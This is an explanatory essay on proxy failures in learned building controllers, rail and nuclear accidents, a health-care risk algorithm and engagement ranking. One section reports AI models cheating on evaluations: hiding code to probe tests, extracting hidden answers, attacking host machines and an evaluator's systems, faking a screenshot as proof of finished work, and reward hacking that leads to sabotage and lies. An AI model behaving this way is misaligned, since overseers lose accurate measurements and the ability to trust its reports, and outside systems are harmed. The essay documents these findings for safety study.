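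A physical test cell falls between a simulator and an occupied building in realism. In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) cite a 2020 survey in which only about 11% of studies of learned building control used real buildings. They tested a deep Q-learning controller for 9 days and a rule-based controller for 22 days in a cell fitted out as a six-person office in Berkeley. The chiller, fans and weather were real. The learned controller kept the room comfortable in some situations but failed in others. They then returned to simulation to compare it with a second learning method, which did better when there were many possible actions.

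The occupants were heated mannequins on a daily schedule. To imitate breathing, the experimenters released 112 litres of carbon dioxide an hour from 8 to 12 and from 1 to 5. The time of day exactly predicted the number of simulated occupants, so a controller that relied on a clock could ventilate as well as one that measured the air. The experimenters would have had to change the schedule to tell the two controllers apart.

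## What is known from controllers that run real infrastructure?

Google has published accounts of learned controllers that ran the cooling in its own data centres and, later, at two commercial sites. None reports a disaster, but the most detailed one records faults much like those researchers had produced in simulators, and it explains how the engineers found them.

### Google's data centres

Around 2014, Google began using machine learning to run its data centres more efficiently. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that only made recommendations. Its neural networks learned from the records of thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that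 a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

In a test at one live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%. PUE dropped when engineers switched the system on and rose when they switched it off. This is fairly good evidence that the system caused the saving, although the figures are Google's own.

PUE can improve while a building's total energy use rises. In a hypothetical case, the servers draw 1,000 kilowatts and everything else draws 120, so PUE is 1.12. The controller lets the room get warmer, which cuts cooling by 20 kilowatts but makes the fans inside the servers speed up and draw 30 more. The building now uses 1,130 kilowatts instead of 1,120, but PUE improves to 1,130/1,030, or about 1.10, because server fans normally count as computing equipment. Measuring cooling energy alone would also show an improvement. Evans and Gao report nothing of this kind, and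 a temperature limit leaves little room for it.

The data centres' operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, and asked whether they could get the same savings without it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a version that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system reads the sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use within a set of safety limits.

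Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The controller discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a second set of limits before carrying it out. Software constantly monitors the plant for violations and keeps it in contact with the controller, which runs in the cloud. After a violation, the plant goes to a neutral state, and a gradual handover prevents sudden changes. Fixed rules can take over at any time, and operators can always override the controller. These layers help against a bad action, but a second check adds no protection if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the first.

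At launch, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% below. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data, but any other changes to the plant would also affect a comparison with historical levels. Gamble and Gao had confined the controller to a narrow range of operation, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A wider range would let the controller optimise harder, so good performance within the narrow range is weak evidence of how it would perform in the wider one.

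Sources disagree about whether this counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it without a public primary source, because it might be predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. The two are hard to separate. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) presents its work as reinforcement learning despite its title. Its system took a few hours to learn to regulate temperature and airflow on a live server floor. Under either name, these are learned controllers that choose actions using predictions that come from training, so the same faults can affect them.

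### Two commercial sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller based on the data-centre algorithm. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, and used BCOOLER to run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. These machines cool water, which then cools the buildings' air.

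BCOOLER's objective is to minimise the plant's energy use. Comfort is enforced only through limits rather than included in the reward. There are 59 limits on the settings BCOOLER may choose and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Luo and colleagues chose limits because they found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty for a given violation should be.

Every five minutes, the controller goes through the following steps.

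1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within the limits on settings.
2. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, each predict the energy use and the constrained sensor readings for the next 15 minutes.
3. BCOOLER discards any combination that might push a reading past its limit, adding the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average as a safety margin.
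4. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the standard deviation. On 5% of occasions, it instead tries a combination that looks promising but uncertain.

The added standard deviation counters the regressional Goodhart effect, since the lowest of 100,000 predictions is likely to be low partly because of prediction error. Errors are more likely where the networks disagree, so BCOOLER penalizes those predictions more. But networks trained on the same data can also share an error, and then the standard deviation is small even though the prediction is wrong.

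Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the plant's existing controller, which followed fixed rules. They excluded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Over about three months at each site, BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the mixed complex. This design gives better evidence than a comparison with past years, and the existing controller was a fair baseline because the engineers had tuned it beforehand.

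Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near capacity and the controller has few choices. They grew during the trial, perhaps because BCOOLER had more data, or because of software fixes or cooler autumn weather. BCOOLER kept within the building managers' limits about as often as the old controller did, and Luo and colleagues inferred from this that comfort had not suffered. That inference depends on how well the limits reflect comfort.

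### What went wrong at the two sites

Early versions of BCOOLER's networks predicted energy use without relying on the settings they were supposed to help choose. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old controller, and its fixed rules had left many settings unchanged throughout. A network could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone.

A hypothetical plant shows how this happens. The load is always 300 or 600 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of cooling), and the old rules run one pump at the lower load and two at the higher. The plant uses 0.4 kilowatts of electricity per ton, plus 30 kilowatts for each running pump. A network that has learned the formula "0.5 kilowatts per ton" makes the following predictions.

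| Load (tons) | Pumps | In the records? | True power use (kW) | Predicted power use (kW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 | Yes | 150 | 150 |
| 600 | 2 | Yes | 300 | 300 |
| 300 | 2 | No | 180 | 150 |
| 600 | 1 | No | 270 | 300 |

The network fits the records perfectly but predicts that running a pump uses no energy, so a controller that relied on it would have no reason to switch one off. All ten networks could learn the same rule, and BCOOLER would then rate the prediction as high-confidence because the networks agreed.

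The load in this example is a proxy cue, like the brake light on the dashboard, and prediction error is just as poor at revealing it. Luo and colleagues instead wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. Each test changes only one setting and compares the predicted change with the change an engineer would expect. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy at a load of 200 tons and less at 800. They tested a few dozen such relationships and used the average result as their main criterion for deploying a new model.

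Luo and colleagues cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 so that the networks would use the settings, sometimes accepting a larger prediction error. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use. Luo and colleagues then trained them only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, during which it had varied the settings, although there was about ten times as much data from the old controller. They could not measure how much each remedy helped, because a fair comparison of two versions would have taken longer than the trials allowed.

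BCOOLER also exploited a mismatch between temperature sensors. The water in the pipe shared by all the chillers had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a sensor in that pipe. Each chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that the shared sensor measured at 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared sensor's reading to exactly 45°F.

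Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is right if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the shared sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F and BCOOLER had found a way to exceed the limit, which a check against that sensor would not have caught. The disagreement alone does not show which sensor was wrong, and slightly warm water would have done little harm. Still, of the faults in these accounts, this comes closest to a deployed controller exploiting a proxy. A controller that always set the chiller to 45°F would have wasted some energy but left a margin for the sensor error.

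Other sensors were stuck on one value, gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these problems, but the engineers found some only by watching BCOOLER's performance or noticing that the plant had gone back to the old rules. A stuck sensor is like the stopped clock in *Starfish* because its reading stays plausible while conditions change.

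Writing down the limits was also difficult. Building managers could recognize an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but had never needed to list them all in advance. Sometimes no combination of settings satisfied every limit. At other times, the engineers noticed that the limits kept BCOOLER from doing sensible things that the old controller did. Both kinds of mistake drew attention because they stopped BCOOLER or reduced its savings. A missing limit would tend to increase the savings, so the engineers would have had less reason to look for it.

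The old controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. The plant reverted automatically to the old controller if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no valid settings, and an operator then had to switch BCOOLER back on. Luo and colleagues also kept some decisions out of the learned part of the system. Hand-written rules determined how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

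### The record of harm

None of these accounts describes a controller harming people by exploiting a proxy or relying on a wrong cue. That is reassuring about chiller plants under close supervision, but for several reasons, harm might not have appeared even if learned controllers were fairly dangerous.

First, these controllers have had little use on real infrastructure. BCOOLER controlled two sites on alternate days for three months, which comes to about 45 days at each site and 90 in total. If each day carried the same independent chance of a harmful failure, a controller that averaged one failure every three months would still have a 37% chance of getting through 90 days without one, and a controller that averaged one a month would have about a 5% chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes the trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The earlier field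 trials of learned building control that Luo and colleagues list covered one room, one floor of an office building, and the hot water and heat pumps of 20 houses.

These controllers also could do little harm to people. BCOOLER could set a chiller's water temperature only between 40 and 52°F, and it did not control the fans and dampers that bring in fresh air, so it could not have repeated the disaster in *Starfish*. Overheating in a data centre mainly threatens the servers. The hard limits and the automatic fallback to the old rules reduced the danger further. Without them, the 47°F setting could have become 50°F.

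Underreporting is a weaker explanation for the lack of reported injuries, though it can't be dismissed, because the companies that built the controllers wrote the accounts, and harm from poor cooling would be hard to trace to a controller's reward. But Luo and colleagues describe their technical problems at length, and short trials with narrow authority are enough to explain why nobody was hurt. That explanation is no reassurance about power grids, water supply, traffic signals or railways, where a controller may have much more power over people's safety.

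A control system can also contain a dangerous fault for years before it harms anyone, as happened on the Washington Metro with a system that did not use machine learning.

### The undetected train at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station in Washington, DC. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and emergency vehicles took 52 people to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traces the crash to the equipment that was supposed to detect trains.

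The Metro's track is divided into electrical sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each circuit sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, a relay closes and the control system treats the track as vacant. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the relay opens and the system treats the track as occupied. A broken wire has the same effect. The arrival of the signal is a proxy for an empty track, and the designers chose it so that most faults would stop trains.

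The fault at Fort Totten made an occupied track appear empty. Transistors in the transmitter produced stray electrical pulses, which travelled through the equipment rack to the receiver without reaching the rails. The pulses resembled the real signal closely enough to close the relay while a train was on the track.

The trouble at this circuit began on 17 June, when a crew replaced the device that connected the transmitter to the rails. To get the circuit working again, they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. The new setting was within the normal range, but it made the stray pulses strong enough to register as the signal. From then on, the circuit detected almost no trains.

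This did no harm for five days. The system sends speed commands only to trains it has detected, and a train without a command brakes to a stop. Trains usually entered the faulty circuit fast enough to coast into the next one, where they were detected and received commands again. On 22 June, train 214 entered at about 25 miles per hour, below its permitted 45, because another train was close ahead. It stopped with its whole length inside the 738-foot circuit, where the system could not detect it.

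The train behind it, train 112, was running automatically and had stopped to keep its distance. Once train 214 disappeared from the system, train 112 received a command to proceed at 55 miles per hour. It hit train 214 less than a minute later. A curve and a fence had hidden the stationary train, and the operator of train 112 applied the emergency brake too late to avoid the collision.

The Metro had been warned four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two trains in succession, and the operators of the trains behind them braked by hand, stopping an estimated 50 feet and 20 feet from the trains ahead. Engineers suspected a short circuit between two cables but never found a definite cause. They replaced every component of the circuit. One engineer kept the old modules and examined them, but his instrument could not have shown the stray pulses that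 investigators found in the same modules in 2009. The Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains on and off since at least October 1988, the earliest date for which data survived.

After Rosslyn, the Metro's engineers introduced two measures that could have exposed the fault at Fort Totten. One was software that searched past records for circuits that became vacant implausibly soon after a train reached the next one. The engineers recommended running it every month, but the Metro had no records showing that anyone did. The other was a test that imitated a train's wheels by placing a metal link across the rails in the middle of the circuit as well as at one end. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about this test.

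On 17 June 2009, technicians ran a routine test on the faulty circuit, placing the link at one end only. The circuit detected the link, so the technicians concluded that it was safe. After the crash, investigators found that the circuit still detected a link at that end but not one in the middle. The routine test was therefore a second failed proxy.

The system also raised alarms, but in a normal week the control centre received about 5,000 for circuits that registered a train when none was there and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to have missed one. The software treated both kinds as minor and cleared them after 60 seconds if nobody responded. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger. Someone had opened a work order on the morning of 17 June because the circuit kept switching between "vacant" and "occupied", but the repair staff had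 not acted on it by the time the trains collided.

The Metro later tested 1,482 other circuits. It found stray pulses of the Fort Totten type in 82 of them, and in eight of those the pulses were strong enough to need correction.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a lamp in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

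The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found that the plant had installed the lamp because the valve had stuck open once before, about a year earlier. But the lamp showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. It was accurate as long as the valve obeyed its commands, and became misleading only when the valve stuck, the one situation in which the operators needed it.

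The lamp was only one cause of the accident. Emergency pumps automatically began replacing the lost water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, at a specified level, and they feared that the system was filling up completely. Much of the reactor core then went without water for long periods. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

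The level in the pressurizer was a second misleading signal, and it had also failed before. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the level rose while the pressure fell. The operators cut back the emergency water too, apparently because of the rising level, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not seriously damaged. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer and at another electricity company recognised the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island, but nobody passed clear instructions on to the plants.

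### How these accidents compare with the subway story

In *Starfish* and in both accidents, control depended on a signal that normally agreed with an important fact and then stopped agreeing with it.

| Case | Important fact | Signal | Why they normally agreed | How they came apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Starfish* subway | Need for fresh air | Clock | Both followed the time of day | The clock was out of action |
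| Fort Totten | Whether a train was on the track | Signal at the receiver | A train diverted the signal | Stray pulses imitated the signal |
| Three Mile Island | Whether the valve was closed | Command to close it | The command normally closed the valve | The valve stuck |

Each signal had a different causal relation to the condition it stood for. The track signal was an effect of the track being empty, so something else could produce the same signal. The valve command was a cause of the valve closing, so it could be sent while the valve stayed open. The clock neither caused the need for air nor resulted from it. All three arrangements can work for years, and in ordinary records each signal may look as reliable as a direct measurement.

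The accidents did not involve a trained controller. Engineers had chosen the track signal and wired the lamp, so anyone with the design documents could find out what each one measured. The subway controller in the novel came to rely on the clock through training. Its fault was harder to foresee because nobody had chosen the clock, and the controller's owners did not know they needed to keep it working.

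BCOOLER's 47°F setting is the only one of these cases in which a search for a better score led a machine to take advantage of a gap between two measurements, though it is a smaller matter than either accident. Neither accident involved a machine optimising a proxy. The Metro's control system did not search for ways to make tracks look vacant, and the lamp's owners gained nothing when it was lit. The pressurizer level comes a little closer to Goodhart's law, because the operators harmed the reactor by acting to hold a measured quantity at its target. But the level was already misleading before they cut the flow of water, so their attempt to control it did not cause the mismatch.

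## Where else have deployed systems optimised the wrong measure?

Outside physical control, some deployed systems optimise a proxy openly, and in a few cases researchers have measured the true objective as well.

### Medical costs as a proxy for illness

US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places in these programmes are expensive, so many systems use commercial software to identify which patients should get them. The software typically predicts how much each patient will cost in the coming year and uses that figure as a measure of need.

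*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind, which did not use race as an input. The study used its scores for patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' health records and insurance claims. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

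At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The gap came from using cost as the target. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, to lower trust in the health system, and to how doctors perceive Black patients.

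Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending in one group and $1,600 in another, where patients have more trouble getting care. A programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000 then takes patients from the first group once they have four conditions, but from the second only once they have five. This gap remains even if the cost predictions are exactly right for every patient.

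Two obvious checks would have missed the problem. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have shown almost no bias, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Comparing the share of Black patients among those selected automatically (17.7%) with their share of the sample (11.9%) would have suggested that the algorithm favoured them, because this comparison ignores how much sicker they were.

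To measure the shortfall, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could have matched this result, because the simulation used illness records from the year the algorithm was trying to predict.

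In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target. They trained new algorithms in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The algorithm trained on the new target was worse at identifying expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

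Whether that is a real loss depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs is reasonable if the aim is to save money, as it partly was here. But they cite evidence that these programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, so a measure of illness seems closer to the true objective.

Human judgement corrected very little of the bias. Although doctors could see further information about each patient, only 19.2% of the people who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

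*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to study how the choice of inputs matters when the target is biased. Adding inputs does not necessarily help. For example, including distance from a clinic could improve a prediction of cost but make it a worse guide to illness, because people who live far away get less treatment for the same condition.

Cost was a badly chosen proxy objective, but the study does not show a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The difference in spending existed before anyone selected patients by cost, and there is no evidence that selection widened it.

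### Engagement as a proxy for what users want

In early 2023, Twitter's standard timeline ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as how likely a user was to reply, retweet or linger. Twitter had found in experiments that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than when tweets were shown newest first. But time spent is a poor test of the ranking because it is close to what the ranking optimises.

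*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. The study collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in the United States: the first ten that the ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

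Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's sophisticated prediction system therefore did slightly worse on political tweets than sorting by time. If ratings were normally distributed, someone comparing a random political tweet from each set would prefer the ranked one about 45% of the time.

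The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading them. As with medical costs, the overall average would have been reassuring, because its small gain hid the loss on political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets they had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking. But most of the reduction in hostility came from leaving out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If people benefit from seeing views they dislike, their stated preferences are also an incomplete proxy for what is good for them.

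That last result is tentative because there were only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Above all, the study measured reactions to single tweets, not long-term welfare. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found that ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months. The evidence that engagement ranking departs from what users say they want is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does lasting harm.

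### AI models that cheat on their tests

Gao and colleagues had to deliberately optimise against a reward model to see true performance fall. By 2026, organisations that test AI models were finding reward hacking without looking for it, because it interfered with their measurements.

METR (2026), a research organisation, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

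METR tested GPT-5.6 to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
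| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how the estimate can move so far. Suppose a model passes every short task, and on ten long tasks it solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate on the long tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. In the first case, the rate falls below 50% at some length between the short and long tasks. In the other two, it stays above 50% at both lengths, so the evaluator has to guess, without data, how much longer tasks would have to be for it to fall that far.

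METR normally counts cheating as failure, but even that figure could be misleading, because a model that cheats on a task has not shown whether it could have solved it honestly. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

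Models from more than one company have tried to cheat on evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it checked attempted to cheat some of the time. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. Some searched the internet for the solution or attacked the machine they were running on. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

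More capable models did not cheat consistently more often in AISI's tests, whereas larger networks generally did worse on the true reward in simulations by Pan and colleagues. The studies made different comparisons. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network while keeping the reward the same, but AISI compared models that several companies had trained in different ways, and it suspects that training methods matter a great deal. AISI's result therefore does not rule out an effect of capability, though it suggests that better training can offset one.

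METR also examined the most capable models inside four AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one agent that faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was done. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken such extreme steps to gain long-term power.

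80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the pattern to how companies train these models. Training rewards a model for convincing its developers that it has solved a problem, which is only a proxy for solving it. A model can most easily earn this reward without solving the problem on hard tasks, where an honest solution is difficult to find and a false one may be difficult to recognise.

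Learning to cheat can also affect a model's behaviour beyond the tasks where cheating was rewarded. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes research in which the AI company Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to cheat could go on to deceive people and sabotage work, and strict instructions not to cheat made this worse.

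Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would lead to the same result. But it shows that a flawed reward can produce a second fault, similar to goal misgeneralisation, in which the model carries what it learned into situations where cheating earns nothing. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found some of the same effect in training outside a company's production systems, so the effect does not seem to depend on Anthropic's set-up.

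Misbehaving agents can also reach other companies' systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face over several days.

### Rates of failure

These cases show that deployed systems can optimise the wrong measure, and how, but not how often they do. Researchers had reasons to look where they did, and they rarely write papers about proxies that caused no trouble, so a list of failures may make the technology look more dangerous than it is. Estimating how often these failures happen requires a count of the occasions when they could have happened.

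There is some evidence that the cost proxy was typical of health-care software. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs. The size of the racial gap, however, comes from one algorithm at one hospital. In the Twitter study, Milli and colleagues compared every tweet they collected, not just the worst ones, but they covered only one platform during two weeks.

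More rates of this failure have been published for language models than for any other kind of system. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that models cheated in 16% of their successful runs on METR's hardest tasks. Someone who took the scores at face value would have been wrong about roughly one success in six. The share of all runs that involved cheating could be higher or lower, because it also depends on how often models cheated but still failed.

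Developers also measure cheating on tasks that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published results, gives the cheating rates for two of the company's models.

| Impossible task | Model | Without an instruction against cheating | With one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
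| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model, Mythos Preview, cheated less in all four comparisons. An instruction against cheating reduced it in three of the four cases, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction when using a graphical interface. The numbers of trials may be small, since all the coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 trials each. If so, the two models differ by only three trials without the instruction. Ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution, so the models probably cheat less often in normal use than they did here.

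Serious incidents are far rarer. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real third party's systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and the AI agent it relied on could have overlooked others.

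The published rates range from almost half to a few in a hundred thousand, mostly because they count different things. Some cover impossible tasks, where cheating is the only way to score, while others cover all transcripts, including many runs in which the model had little reason to break any rule. AISI says its own counts are lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cheating.

None of these figures can be applied to ventilation or traffic signals. The accounts of BCOOLER and of Google's data centres contain no information on how often a controller's choices raised the score while worsening performance on the true objective.

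### What carries over to infrastructure

Reward hacking requires a measurable score, a flaw in that score, and a search strong enough to find unusual ways of raising it. Infrastructure controllers can have all three. For example, BCOOLER's search found the mismatch between temperature sensors without any concept of a sensor.

The fault in the health-care algorithm could also occur in a control system. Suppose a metro operator has a fixed amount of fan power to share among its stations, and trains a controller to share it according to each station's predicted energy use, assuming that stations which use more energy need more air. One station's fans were broken for half of last year, so its records show low energy use and the controller gives it little power. The station then uses little energy, as predicted. An engineer who checked the predictions against the meters would find them accurate,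 even though passengers at that station were breathing stale air.

Engagement ranking closely parallels traffic control, where a good regional average can hide a few drivers who wait indefinitely on a side street. In both cases, measuring the true objective separately for each group of people or places would reveal much more than the average does.

Other features of the language-model cases do not apply to an ordinary learned controller. GPT-5.6 Sol could read its instructions, write programs and extract hidden source code, but a controller that only sets fan speeds can do none of these things. It normally has no access to the code that calculates its score, so it can raise the score only through the equipment it controls. It cannot break into another company's computers, though it can still exploit a badly placed or faulty sensor.

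METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, so a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. A fan controller cannot recognise a test, but it can behave differently in one because its inputs differ. For example, the mannequins in the Berkeley test cell kept to a fixed daily schedule that real office workers would not follow. Engineers can fix that by making the test conditions more like real use, but a more realistic test of a language model might still contain some clue that it was a test.

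These differences depend on the kind of system in control. If an operator let a language-model agent run a plant through its control software, the agent might be able to read the alarm limits, edit the logs and recognise an inspection. The evidence from METR and AISI would then apply much more directly.

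## Under what conditions do proxy failures go unnoticed?

A controller can rely on a bad proxy for years before anyone finds out. People discover the fault only if the proxy diverges from the true objective, someone measures the difference, and someone acts on the measurement. Several common conditions prevent one or more of these steps, and most of them have existed for as long as automatic control has.

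### The cue and the need rarely separate

Suppose a fan controller relies on a station clock that stops, on average, once in ten years, at random. The chance that a trial of t years includes at least one stop is

1 − e^(−t/10).

| Length of trial | Chance that it includes a stop |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 9.5% |
| 5 years | 39% |
| 10 years | 63% |
| 30 years | 95% |

If the clock stops once every ten years on average, a trial must run for 10 × ln 20, or about 30 years, to have a 95% chance of including a stop. That is probably longer than anyone will keep the controller. A shorter trial without a stop is only weak evidence that stops are rare. After one year without a stop, the operator can be 95% confident only that the clock stops less than about three times a year on average.

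Testing on held-out data does not help if the data come from the same period. If engineers hold back a random fifth of one year's records, that fifth has about a 2% chance of including a stop. Even if it includes a one-hour stop, that is only one hour in about 1,750, so a controller that follows the clock would still be right more than 99.9% of the time.

The calculation assumes a constant rate of stops. New clocks may be more reliable than old ones, in which case a trial soon after installation is even less likely to include a stop. A stop also does harm only when the platform is crowded. If the platform is crowded for four hours a day and staff repair the clock within minutes, only about one stop in six, or one every 60 years, leaves a crowd without ventilation. The other stops do no harm, and an operator can learn of the fault from them only by checking what the fans did while the clock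 was stopped.

### Operators watch the measure that the controller optimises

If engineers train a controller to lower one carbon dioxide reading, and the control room displays the same reading, then anything that lowers the reading without improving the air looks like an improvement. Measuring again may not reveal the error. In the earlier example with 1,000 fan schedules, the winner had an average score of 4.58 but a true value of only 2.29. If the difference came from luck on one evening, the score on a second evening would average 2.29 and reveal the error. But if the winning schedule blew clean air past the sensor, it would score about 4.58 every evening.

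This happened to some extent with the cooling controller BCOOLER, because its engineers judged comfort by the same limits and sensors the controller used to choose its actions.

An accident at an English oil depot shows how much can depend on one instrument, although the depot had no learned controller. *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major industrial hazards, describes a pipeline filling a tank with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. A single gauge measured the level in the tank and supplied both the control room display and all three high-level alarms.

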